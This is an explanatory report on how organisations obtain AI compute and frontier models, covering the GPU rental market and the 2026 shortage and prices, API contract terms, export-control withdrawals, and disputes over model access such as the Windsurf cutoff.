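# Access to AI compute and frontier models: commercial, open and public arrangements

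## What access to compute and models consists of

AI systems like ChatGPT depend on compute and frontier models, which few organisations own. Compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the data centres that house them. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A university, hospital or small company that wants either has to get it from somebody else. It may rent chips by the hour, pay a developer for each request it sends to a model, download a model that a developer has published, or apply to a public body for time on a government-funded machine. Each route has its own rules about who can use it, at what price and on what conditions. These rules affect how widely people can use AI, how easily criminals can misuse it, and how much power the owners have over their customers.

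### The four layers of supply

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. ChatGPT, for example, is an application that sends a user's question to a model. When the paper was written, that model was GPT-4, which ran in Microsoft's cloud on processors that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made. A shortage or a refusal to supply at one layer therefore affects every layer above it. A start-up with a good application may have nothing to sell if the owner of the model it relies on refuses access, and the model's owner depends in much the same way on its chip suppliers.

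The stack is a simplification. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map dealings among about 9,700 organisations, and describes the result as a network rather than a chain. A cloud provider may also train models and distribute applications, and so compete with the customers it supplies. Investment can also be circular, as when one company invests in a second, the second in a third, and the third in the first. The map is densest around the 36 model developers from which the search began, and it misses private deals, so it is better evidence that such ties exist than of how common they are.

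### Training, inference and weights

A model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the mistakes the model makes on examples. In pre-training, the most expensive stage, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

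Post-training then refines the model. The form that matters most to outsiders is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a narrower set of data, such as radiological images. Fine-tuning needs far less compute than pre-training, so an organisation that lacks the compute to build a frontier model may still be able to adapt one.

Running a trained model to produce an answer is called inference, and it uses compute every time. Newer "reasoning" models use more compute per answer because they work through intermediate steps before they reply. A shortage of chips is therefore a problem for people who only want to use a model, as well as for those who want to build one.

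The usual unit of compute is the GPU-hour, one AI chip used for one hour. Since chips differ in computing capacity, analysts often convert a stock of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total capacity.

### Using a model and holding its weights

Anyone who holds a model's weights can run and alter it, while everyone else depends on a holder for access. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells use of the model, often through an API, an interface through which the customer's software sends requests to the provider's machines and receives answers. The provider pays for the hardware and keeps control of the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can do: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, cut off a user, update the safeguards, and discontinue the model.

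These powers also create risks for the customer. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model behind an API can change without notice. Heavy demand from other customers can slow the model's replies, and anything confidential in a request goes to the provider's machines.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer has none of a host's control over those copies. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) treats this as an advantage for national independence, since sensitive data can stay in the country and the developer cannot revoke access. It also weakens security, because the developer cannot see or stop misuse and users can fine-tune the safeguards away. The panel rates the developer's ability to prevent misuse as "almost none" for open-weight models and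 "maximum but currently insufficient" for proprietary ones.

In a middle case, an organisation downloads a model's weights and runs them on rented cloud machines. If the cloud company ends the rental, the organisation still has the weights and can move them to another host, whereas a customer who loses an API account for a closed model has no copy to move.

### Why a released model may still be out of reach

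Solaiman and colleagues argue that releasing a component of an AI model, such as its weights, makes it available, but that people also need the means to use it. They group these means under three headings. Resourcing covers hardware and money. Technical usability covers interfaces, software, skill, licences and restrictions by age or country. Utility is how well the model serves the user's purpose, for instance whether it works well in the user's language. Much of the public debate about AI models is only about whether a developer has released the weights.

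One comparison uses Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, to illustrate the resources needed to run a model. The model is free to download, but running it in compressed form takes at least eight H100 chips, which at about $25,000 each come to $200,000 before the cost of servers. Running it at full precision with the longest inputs it accepts takes twelve chips, or $300,000. At the early 2025 API prices listed in the same comparison, $300,000 would have bought nearly 19 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of output from a company that hosted the model. Buying hardware to run the free weights therefore makes sense for a very heavy user, or for one with another reason to keep the model in-house, such as handling patient records.

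A model's usefulness can depend on the languages it supports, whether it is open or closed. The documentation for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, listed eight languages, which did not include Swahili. The documentation for GPT-4, a closed model, and DeepSeek v3, an open-weight model from China, did list Swahili. For a developer in Dar es Salaam, that difference may have mattered more than whether a model's weights were open.

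Access to a model comes in degrees, but it varies in more than one respect. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) describe it by three elements: which part of the model somebody can reach, what they may do with it, and which group they belong to. They warn that calling access a "spectrum" suggests that more access always supports proportionally more uses. A developer might let a government institute inspect the weights, let selected researchers fine-tune through an API, and give the public a chat window. None of these groups has more access than the others in every respect that counts. The researchers, for example, can change how the model behaves but cannot inspect its weights.

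Even with full use of a model, an organisation may not benefit from it. The United Nations panel treats access as one early step, after which the organisation still needs skilled staff, usable data and changes to the way it works.

### Six questions that define an access regime

An access regime is the set of rules for who may use a resource, at what price, in what order and on what conditions, and how access can end. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) uses the phrase more narrowly, to mean all the kinds of access that a developer gives to different groups. The wider sense is useful because it covers chips as well as models. Any such regime can be described by answering six questions.

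1. Who is eligible? Providers may restrict access by age, country, profession or employer. Some simply block internet addresses from regions that they do not serve.
2. Who decides? It may be a company, a ministry or a committee of scientists. For frontier models it is mostly companies: the United Nations panel reports that the private sector produced 91% of notable models in 2025, and that many decisions about access consequently sit inside private firms.
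3. What does it cost? A user may pay per token, per GPU-hour or for hardware up front. Where the price is zero, the user often pays in time, by writing an application and waiting for the answer.
4. Who comes first when supply is short? The owner can raise the price, run a queue, cap each customer's requests or favour certain users, possibly including its own business.
5. What uses do the rules allow? Some licences permit research and forbid commercial deployment, for example.
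6. How does access end, and can a user appeal against a refusal or a withdrawal?

Access regimes tend to be most explicit about price and least explicit about when access can be withdrawn. Kembery and Reed found in 2024 that developers' decisions about access were ad hoc and opaque. OpenAI's safety framework at that time, for instance, provided for restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for deciding which parties were trusted. Kembery and Reed propose that developers commit in advance to conditions for granting or revoking each kind of access for each group. Such commitments would help customers plan, but they would also limit how developers could respond to unforeseen dangers, which is presumably part of why companies prefer discretion.

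The answers to the six questions can change quickly, as they did in June 2026. On June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from distributing its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The decision about who could have access passed from a company to a government, and eligibility came to depend on nationality. Anthropic said it had no choice but to disable both models for everyone, so American customers also lost access, although the order did not target them. Anthropic's older, less powerful models stayed available throughout.

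### Commercial, open and public arrangements

In commercial arrangements, a company owns the resource and sells the use of it. Cloud companies rent out chips, and model developers charge for requests to closed models. The owner sets the price and terms, within the law, and can generally refuse a customer. Sometimes customers must also apply and qualify, an arrangement known as vetted access. Anthropic (2026), for example, requires this of security teams that want to use some of its strongest cybersecurity capabilities.

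The open family consists mainly of open-weight models. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most later decisions about access to it. A licence may still restrict what users do, though it is difficult to enforce once copies have spread. Some developers also publish training data or code, which lets others study how the model was made and perhaps reproduce it. A file can be copied at almost no cost, but two people cannot use the same chip at full capacity at once, so compute must still be rationed even when models are open.

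In public arrangements, a public body pays for compute or a model and allocates it by criteria other than willingness to pay, such as scientific merit. One aim is to serve users who can't afford market prices. Another is to keep private providers' prices in check. Equitable Growth's *Understanding market concentration in the AI supply chain* recommends public cloud services partly because they would set a baseline for fair prices. Because their budgets are limited, public schemes usually have to turn some applicants away.

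Most arrangements mix commercial, open and public access. Several companies may sell API access to the same open-weight model, so a customer gets the convenience of a hosted service and can switch to another if one host fails. Cloud companies give researchers free credits. A government can restrict a commercial product that it neither owns nor paid for, as the June order did.

### Three users

Three imagined users, each with a different need, make the six questions concrete.

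The first is a university research group that needs 100,000 GPU-hours, or 64 chips running continuously for about 65 days. That is very little for a frontier developer, since a training cluster of 20,000 chips uses as many in five hours. But according to Solaiman and colleagues, full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, which means at least 41 H100 chips at the same time. A single eight-chip server would take 17 months to deliver the 100,000 hours and does not have enough memory for that job. The group therefore cares about both price and whether it can get enough chips at once before its grant runs out.

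The second is a start-up whose product runs on a closed model. Each customer request becomes a request to the developer's API, so the start-up's costs rise with its sales and its service stops when the API does. It has little trouble getting access, because a developer wants paying customers. It then risks a higher price, a changed model, a competing product from its own supplier, or a withdrawal like the one in June. After that withdrawal, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told companies to examine how deeply they had built AI models into their tools and what they would need to keep operating.

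The third is the security team of a hospital outside the United States, which wants a frontier model to find flaws in the hospital's software before attackers do. This need is easy to defend, but it is uncertain whether the team would get access. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme to secure critical software. When it later expanded the programme, it estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, far more than an attack on any single hospital would. American hospitals felt left out too. In the Becker's article *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*, the digital chief of a Florida health system noted that healthcare seemed to be missing from the partner list, and described a sector with old software and thin or negative margins.

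The hospital's nationality makes its position worse. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that when the US government let Mythos 5 return in late June, only selected American organisations got access. According to Fortune (2026), Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals in the United Kingdom had suddenly lost access to Fable 5, the less restricted model. An open-weight model would spare the team the risk of suddenly losing access and keep its data in the building. However, the hospital may not have the hardware and specialist staff to run one, and the model would have to be good enough to find the flaws.

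## How companies rent AI compute and ration it

The university group that needs 100,000 GPU-hours can rent from two kinds of company. Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, own the largest data-centre fleets and rent out chips alongside many other services. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer companies that mainly buy AI chips and rent them out. Both quote prices per GPU-hour, but the price depends on how many chips the customer rents, for how long, and how much it pays in advance. During the shortage of 2026, those terms also determined whether a customer got any chips.

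### What a customer can rent

The simplest product is on-demand capacity. The customer starts a machine when needed, pays by the hour and can stop at any time. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), an account of the rental market by a chip research firm, providers usually fix the on-demand price and change it only occasionally. When demand rises, the price may therefore stay the same for weeks while the machines run out.

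Spot capacity is also rented by the hour, but the provider can take the machine back when another customer needs it. It is usually cheaper for that reason, and it suits work that can stop and restart. It was not always cheap in the spring of 2026, when customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for spot use of a B200, a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Price reports also use "spot" more loosely, for any short rental at the going rate.

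Most spending on rented AI compute goes to reserved capacity, where the customer commits to a number of chips for months or years. Ordinary companies and smaller AI developers tend to sign for one to three years. The largest AI developers sign for four or five, and a single deal can cover 24,000 to 48,000 chips. Providers and customers negotiate these contracts privately, so public list prices are a poor guide to what customers pay.

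A reserved contract is often "take or pay", so the customer owes the full amount even if the chips sit idle. Providers normally want part of the money upfront. Sacra's *Fluidstack becomes financed infrastructure provider* puts the usual upfront payment at 25% to 50% for two- to three-year contracts with Fluidstack, a neocloud. Rich customers pay deposits too. Microsoft prepaid 20% of a five-year, $9.7 billion contract with the data-centre company IREN, according to Windows Central's *Another billion‑dollar bet*.

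Rental terms became stricter for small customers as chips grew scarce. Start-ups could once rent a cluster from Amazon without a multiyear commitment. By October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, cloud providers were requiring multiyear contracts with upfront costs often as high as 30%. Some also wanted a guarantor, another company that would promise to pay if the start-up couldn't.

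### Why providers do not simply raise the price

A provider with too few chips could raise its price until demand matched its supply, and some come close to doing this. Nebius auctions part of its capacity, and its chief revenue officer said in October that the latest auction showed prices still rising (Ko, *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박*). But most providers also choose among customers by size and commitment, for good commercial reasons.

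Providers want long contracts mainly because of debt. A provider has to buy chips before earning anything from them, often with borrowed money, and rents may fall before it has repaid the loan. A five-year contract moves that risk to the customer. SemiAnalysis explains that neoclouds use such contracts to borrow on better terms, with loans that last as long as the contracts. CoreWeave owes about $50 billion, and Asianet Newsable's *CRWV Stock Hits 17-Month Low Before Reversing Losses* reports that more than a third of this is loans for particular data centres or chips, which CoreWeave repays from customer contracts. Lenders value a promise to pay from Microsoft much more than the same promise from a two-year-old start-up, though the start-up can make up some of the difference with a deposit or a guarantor.

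Large contracts also save on selling costs, since one can bring in as much revenue as dozens of small ones with far fewer salespeople. A hyperscaler has another reason to favor its biggest customers, since they also buy storage, databases and office software from it, and it presumably does not want to lose all that business over a shortage of chips.

SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, instead prefers short contracts at close to spot rates. Musk told investors in October that SpaceX's contracts were renewing at higher prices, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight*. An owner that expects rents to rise benefits from short contracts. A provider's preference for long commitments therefore depends on its debts and price expectations, and could weaken if either changed.

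### Microsoft's tiers and the shortage of 2026

The most detailed account of rationing concerns Microsoft. The Information (2026) reported in April that Microsoft and other cloud companies were diverting chips to their own teams and to bigger customers. Wallstreetcn's *算力 “阶级森严”?* (2026), which relays the details, describes three tiers of customer at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. About 1,000 of the biggest spenders come first. Middle-tier customers spend less but still have their own sales representatives. The smallest customers deal with distributors instead of Microsoft. This description comes from a Microsoft insider, not from a published policy.

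Microsoft also required customers who wanted Blackwell chips to rent at least 1,000 of them for at least a year. Customers could rent older chips in smaller numbers, after a wait of weeks or months. Microsoft told its staff that customers should expect long waits until at least the end of 2026.

Pay-as-you-go customers faced a third rule, "use it or lose it". Microsoft tracked how much they used their chips and could withdraw access if servers sat idle for even a few hours. The same applied to start-ups using free credits. The rule is defensible because shortages encourage hoarding. SemiAnalysis found that customers with on-demand machines were refusing to give them up, even after price rises. Exame (2026) cites a Cast AI report that 95% of the GPU capacity set aside by thousands of organisations was idle. Cast AI sells software for reducing cloud bills, so it has an interest in finding waste,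 but even a much lower figure would mean that many chips were idle while other customers waited. But the rule is hard on small research teams, who often run an experiment, stop to study the results and then run another.

Krea, a start-up that makes image-generation models, faced these barriers even though it had raised $83 million. It was renting several hundred Blackwell chips for six months at $2.80 an hour each. When it tried to rent more, some sales representatives stopped answering its calls, and others would not negotiate without a three-year commitment. Krea eventually signed for one year at $3.70 an hour per chip, 32% more than before.

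CoreWeave tightened its terms in the same way. Late in 2025 it raised prices by more than 20% and began asking smaller customers to commit for at least three years instead of one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. It raised prices again by about 25% in July 2026 and reportedly by another 10% before October. Another provider, Lightning AI, had about 40,000 chips in April and orders for about 400,000 from some 40 customers. That ratio probably overstates the shortage, because customers desperate for chips will ask several providers at once.

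### Prices from the autumn of 2025 to December 2026

SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month about contracts for the H100, an older Nvidia chip whose rental price the industry uses as a benchmark. The price of a one-year contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows that the middle half of contracts ranged from $2.00 to $2.70 in March, and that on-demand H100s were sold out from February to April. Prices were higher in early 2023, when the same range was $2.70 to $3.40, but the recent rise was surprising because most observers had expected the rent for such an old chip to keep falling.

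Prices for Blackwell chips rose faster and swung more widely. Ornn, a company that publishes compute prices, put the spot price of a Blackwell chip at $4.08 an hour in April, up 48% in two months. *Alarmzeichen für NVIDIA-Aktie?* (2026) reports that the B200 reached $6.11 on May 30 and then dropped to $4.22 by June 21. The shortage continued despite this drop. Asianet Newsable reported that by late October, B200 rents were 120% higher than in January and H100 rents were 35% higher.

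In November prices began to fall again. Late in the month SemiAnalysis reported that SpaceX had cut its quotes for small, short-term clusters of Blackwell chips by 20% to 35%, from about $15 an hour or slightly more to between $10 and $12. Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, notes that this brought small customers closer to the rates that Anthropic and Google already paid. Analysts at New Street Research also saw the cut this way, rather than as a collapse, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026).

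But SpaceX was not alone. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* relays an early-December report in which an executive at one AI company said that multiyear rents for some advanced chips had fallen by 30% to 40% within weeks. The head of Featherless AI had just agreed leases of three to five years at up to 20% below October's prices. At an event for trading compute contracts, 59% of those present wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. These are anecdotes, but SemiAnalysis also reported a broader decline on December 4, saying that contract prices for two of the newest chips, the B300 and GB300, had fallen by 10% in November.

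Musk replied that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips and rising for large blocks with fast networks, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. He sells large blocks, so he has a reason to say this, but the claim is plausible. Training a big model requires thousands of chips that exchange data quickly, and many small clusters cannot substitute for one large one. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) also recorded price gains for two older chips, the H100 and H200, in the last week of November.

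At the start of December, the price of small blocks of the newest chips was falling from a very high level, but there was no general collapse. Ornn's B200 price fell by 8.8% between November 8 and 24 and then recovered slightly, reversing only a small part of the year's rise. Small customers stood to gain most from the fall, though it was less clear that their terms were getting easier. Mint reported on December 1 that rising rents were pushing growing Indian start-ups into three-year contracts.

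### What two customers would pay

A start-up that accepted Microsoft's reported minimum of 1,000 Blackwell chips for a year (8,760 hours) would owe about $35.7 million at $4.08 per chip per hour, and a 30% deposit would be $10.7 million. The $4.08 was Ornn's spot price in April, and a one-year contract might have cost more or less. At Krea's rate of $3.70, the bill would be $32.4 million. At either rate, the deposit would be too much for most young companies. Collide, a start-up that builds AI agents for the oil and gas industry, raised $14 million in its first large funding round, and the $10.7 million deposit would have used about three-quarters of it. Collide was instead considering spending about $500,000 on its own chips, which it would keep in rented data-centre space.

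At the March price of $2.35 per H100-hour, the university group's 100,000 GPU-hours would cost $235,000, which looks affordable by comparison. But that price is for customers who sign for a year and typically pay a quarter in advance, and the group wants 64 chips for about 65 days. Renting 64 chips for the full year would cost $1.32 million, and the group would use less than a fifth of the hours. It could instead rent 11 or 12 chips and spread the 100,000 hours over the year, but it would never have enough chips at once for a large job.

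The group might not have found the chips at all. When SemiAnalysis looked for the same number of H100s or H200s, 64, in early 2026, half of the providers it asked were sold out. Some of the largest neoclouds had stopped renting single nodes, the eight-chip servers that make up a cluster.

### Clusters that investors reserve for their start-ups

Some investors now commit to renting compute on behalf of the companies they fund. In 2025 a start-up backed by Y Combinator, which funds and trains very young companies, needed 120 chips for two months but could not find a suitable contract. It needed about 175,000 GPU-hours, not much more than the university group wants. In July 2026 Y Combinator opened a cluster for its start-ups with the cloud company Together AI. According to Together AI (2026), a start-up can book chips for a short period at the rate that normally requires a long commitment.

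The arrangement works because start-ups need chips at different times, so a dozen customers with successive two-month projects can fill a two-year contract that would suit none of them alone. Together AI calls this the first dedicated cluster for Y Combinator companies, although Google Cloud had offered dedicated chips to the summer 2024 group. Some other investors guarantee their companies' contracts. Radical Ventures has a team that tracks available chips and tells compute providers about investments it may make, so that there will be capacity if a deal goes through.

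For a start-up that belongs to such a group, pooling solves the problems of minimum size and contract length. It adds few chips to the total supply, and the Y Combinator cluster was already running at full capacity when Together AI announced it. Pooling also makes access to compute a benefit of having the right investor. SemiAnalysis' *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* describes earlier such clusters that charged start-ups well below the market rate in exchange for shares, which a university or a hospital does not have to offer.

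### Brokers and resale

SF Compute began with a similar idea but opened it to more people. Its founders, Gajewski and Conrad (2023), proposed that start-ups buy one large cluster together and take turns using it. A company that could afford 128 chips for a month could instead use 512 for a week and get its model sooner. Today SF Compute runs a market where customers can rent anything from one node for an hour to thousands of nodes for several years, and resell time they do not need.

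This is the commercial option closest to what the university group wants, since it has no large minimum and doesn't require an investor. The group would probably pay more per hour than a bigger customer. SF Compute's earlier guide, *How the market works*, explains that a seller might charge less per hour for 128 chips over a month than for 16 chips over an hour.

Resale also makes a long contract less risky. SF Compute says that its customers recover 25% of what they spend, on average, by selling idle time. But sellers need buyers, who are scarcest when prices are falling and everyone wants to sell. If the university group signed for 64 chips for a year and could resell the unused time at only half of what it paid, its 100,000 hours would cost about $776,000 instead of $235,000. In early December, World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* reported that several AI companies regretted renting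 so much compute and were trying to sell the surplus. These sales help anyone who wants a small block at short notice.

Traditional brokers match customers with providers and do not run clusters themselves. They can find capacity that a small customer would never hear about, but the customer often cannot see how much of the price the broker keeps. The customer may also have to deal with several companies when a machine fails, a complaint that SF Compute makes about its competitors. The quality of data centres varies too. One that SF Compute's staff visited while looking for spare chips appeared to be a converted chicken coop.

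### Price indices

Until recently, small customers had little idea whether a quote was fair, because large customers negotiated in private. Small customers can now use published price indices from SemiAnalysis, Ornn and others to bargain. Krea, for instance, could have compared its $3.70 with Ornn's $4.08 that month and seen that the increase, though painful, was not out of line with the market.

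The indices can differ considerably. In mid-October, one index of actual H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). For the university group, that is a difference of $79,000. Two contracts for the same chip may not be comparable either, because network speed affects how many hours a job takes, according to TradingCenter's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis*. SemiAnalysis also introduces buyers to sellers, so it takes part in the market it measures. An index doesn't help customers who can't get sales representatives to return their calls.

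### Anthropic rents from SpaceX

The shortage led even direct competitors to do business with each other. Anthropic's Claude competes with Musk's Grok, and in February 2026 Musk called Claude "misanthropic and evil". In late March an Anthropic co-founder visited him to negotiate for compute, because demand for Anthropic's coding tool had exceeded the company's capacity and its service kept failing. Under the resulting deal, announced in May, Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Musk said he could spare it because his company had moved its own training to a newer site, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

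The deal began at $1.25 billion a month and then grew. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports from Anthropic's stock-market filing that payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Payments through 2029 could total up to $120.5 billion, but either company can leave with 90 days' notice once the fixed periods end in January and March 2027. Anthropic thus got hundreds of thousands of chips with a firm commitment of less than a year, while CoreWeave was asking much smaller customers to commit for three years. The same terms also allow SpaceX, a competitor, to end the contract early.

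The deal gave small users more access to Claude but no chips of their own. On the day it was announced, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding tool for paying subscribers and raised its API limits. SemiAnalysis reported in November that Anthropic might not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, although ITHome's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) quotes Musk as saying that Anthropic wants to rent much more. SpaceX is already offering the 50,000 chips to other customers from early 2027 at about $5 per chip-hour. At that rate, the university group would pay about $500,000 for its 100,000 chip-hours, if SpaceX would rent as few as 64 chips at a time.

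## How closed models are sold and how customers lose them

A start-up that builds on a closed model can begin within minutes and avoids the deposits and multiyear contracts of the compute rental market, but it can lose access at a few days' notice.

### What happens when a customer calls a model

The start-up opens an account, accepts the developer's terms and adds a payment method. It then gets a key, a secret string of characters that its software attaches to every request. When a request arrives, the developer's machines check that the key is valid and that the customer is within its rate limit, a cap on requests or tokens in a given period. Automated filters look for forbidden uses. The model then produces an answer, and the system logs the request and adds its tokens to the bill.

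In January 2026 Anthropic's abuse filters mistakenly banned some legitimate accounts, and the company had to reverse the bans, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses*.

Developers usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Suppose the price is $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. The start-up's users make 500,000 requests a month. If each request contains 4,000 tokens and each answer 500, the model reads 2 billion tokens and writes 250 million. The monthly bill is $6,000 for reading plus $3,750 for writing, or $9,750.

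Now suppose the start-up turns its product into an agent that calls the model 20 times per request. If the calls are the same size as before, the bill rises to $195,000 with no increase in users. Large companies have had this problem too. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that by May, Uber and ServiceNow had spent their AI token budgets for the whole year.

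A customer can also buy a closed model through a cloud company, which handles the account and the bill. This gives the customer a second source if direct access fails, but the customer is still bound by the developer's rules. Anthropic (2024) also applied its ban on building competing products to customers who bought Claude through Google's cloud.

### What the contracts allow

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let a business build Claude into its products. The business must follow a usage policy, stay within supported countries and cooperate when Anthropic asks to verify its identity and how it uses Claude. Checks can be much stricter for models with dangerous capabilities. Anthropic may not train models on what business customers send or receive, and it must destroy their confidential material on request, except for backups and anything the law requires it to keep. According to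 ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, Google may use free users' prompts to improve its products, but not those of paying customers.

All three leading developers forbid customers from using their models to build competing models. OpenAI's consumer terms, in force since January 2026, prohibit using output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI". The 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* contains a similar ban. Anthropic's ban is broader because customers may not use Claude "to build a competing product or service" without express approval, even if the customer does not train a model.

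Taken literally, that covers many of Anthropic's customers. A company that sells a coding tool built on Claude competes with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic sells to such companies anyway, but they depend on its continued consent.

A company can also be ineligible because of who owns it. Anthropic said in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that Chinese firms were still getting access through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. According to Plushcap's summary of the same title, Anthropic therefore barred companies that are more than 50% owned by entities from excluded regions, wherever those companies operate. A start-up in Singapore could lose access to Claude if it sold a majority stake to a Chinese investor.

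Anthropic can end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately if it believes the law forbids it to serve the customer. It can also suspend access without advance notice. The grounds include an attack on the service, a breach of the rules and "a material increase in the cost of providing the Services", which is vague enough to cover many situations.

Anthropic accepts no liability for losses that a suspension causes. For most other claims, it limits its liability to the customer's fees over the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits. The start-up with the $9,750 monthly bill could recover at most $117,000 for these claims. It can go to arbitration if the two sides cannot settle a dispute within 45 days, but its own customers may have left by then.

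Developers also retire old models. The start-up then has to move to a newer one and test its product again, because instructions that worked well with the old model may not work as well with the new one.

### Copying a model through its outputs

The best argument for banning rival models concerns distillation, in which a company trains its own model to imitate another model's answers to a large number of questions. This can give the company's model some of the original's abilities for little more than the price of the tokens, a small fraction of what the original developer spent on training. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese start-ups of distilling its models. Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had done so, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026).

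Distillation is hard to distinguish from ordinary use because the developer sees a customer's requests but not what the customer does with the answers. A customer that sends a million varied questions might be training a rival model or might just have many users. Musk made his admission under oath in a lawsuit that was not about distillation.

Developers have also enforced the bans where no one had shown copying. In late July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude and accused it of "a direct violation of our terms of service", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model*. OpenAI had reportedly been using Claude to benchmark its own models and test their safety. Such comparisons help a rival see where it is behind, but they don't transfer Claude's abilities to its models.

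### Windsurf

Windsurf, a start-up that sold an AI coding tool, relied heavily on Claude, and Anthropic had published a case study about Windsurf's rapid growth. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) recounts that by April 2025 Windsurf had annualised revenue of $100 million and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for $3 billion. In early May the press reported that the two companies had reached a deal, though neither had announced one.

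Less than a month later, Anthropic cut nearly all of the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 capacity that it sold directly to Windsurf. In its response, now available as Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), Windsurf complained of less than a week's notice and stressed that it had been willing to pay. It had some capacity from other companies that hosted Claude, but not enough. Free and trial users could now use these models only with their own API keys. To ease demand, Windsurf offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a 25% discount.

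Some frustrated users left for competitors. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* puts Windsurf's annualised revenue at $82 million in July, below the April figure, but the two figures come from different sources and Windsurf had other troubles that month.

Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude. He said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and he pointed to limited compute, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Competition may have been a third motive, since Anthropic had launched Claude Code, a rival to Windsurf, in February.

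Later events suggest that OpenAI's planned takeover of Windsurf mattered most in Anthropic's decision. The deal collapsed in July. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders, and on July 14 the start-up Cognition agreed to buy the rest of the company. By July 16, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model, even though Windsurf still competed with Claude Code and Anthropic's compute shortage had probably not ended that week. The shortage may still explain why Anthropic acted on reports of a takeover instead of waiting for the deal to close.

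### Subscriptions and outside tools

In January 2026 Anthropic began blocking outside coding tools from using its flat-rate subscriptions. Tools such as OpenCode had been sending requests that appeared to come from Claude Code, so their users could run Claude on a plan costing up to $200 a month. One user estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 of tokens at API prices. Outside tools could also keep an agent working all night without the speed limits that Anthropic built into its own tool.

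Anthropic first justified the block by saying that outside tools caused bugs it could not diagnose. In April, when it extended the block to OpenClaw, a popular tool for running agents continuously, it said it had to manage capacity. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying the company was "prioritizing our customers using our products and API". Users of outside tools could still use Claude, but had to pay according to how much they used.

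The capacity argument is credible, because Anthropic was so short of compute in the spring that it went to Musk for more. But the rule also gave Claude Code an advantage over its rivals, because heavy users could run Claude there at a flat price and paid much more for the same work in an outside tool. If heavy use had been the only problem, Anthropic could have capped the tokens on each subscription, regardless of the tool. It moved towards this in May, when it let subscribers use outside tools on its paid plans again, but with a separate monthly credit.

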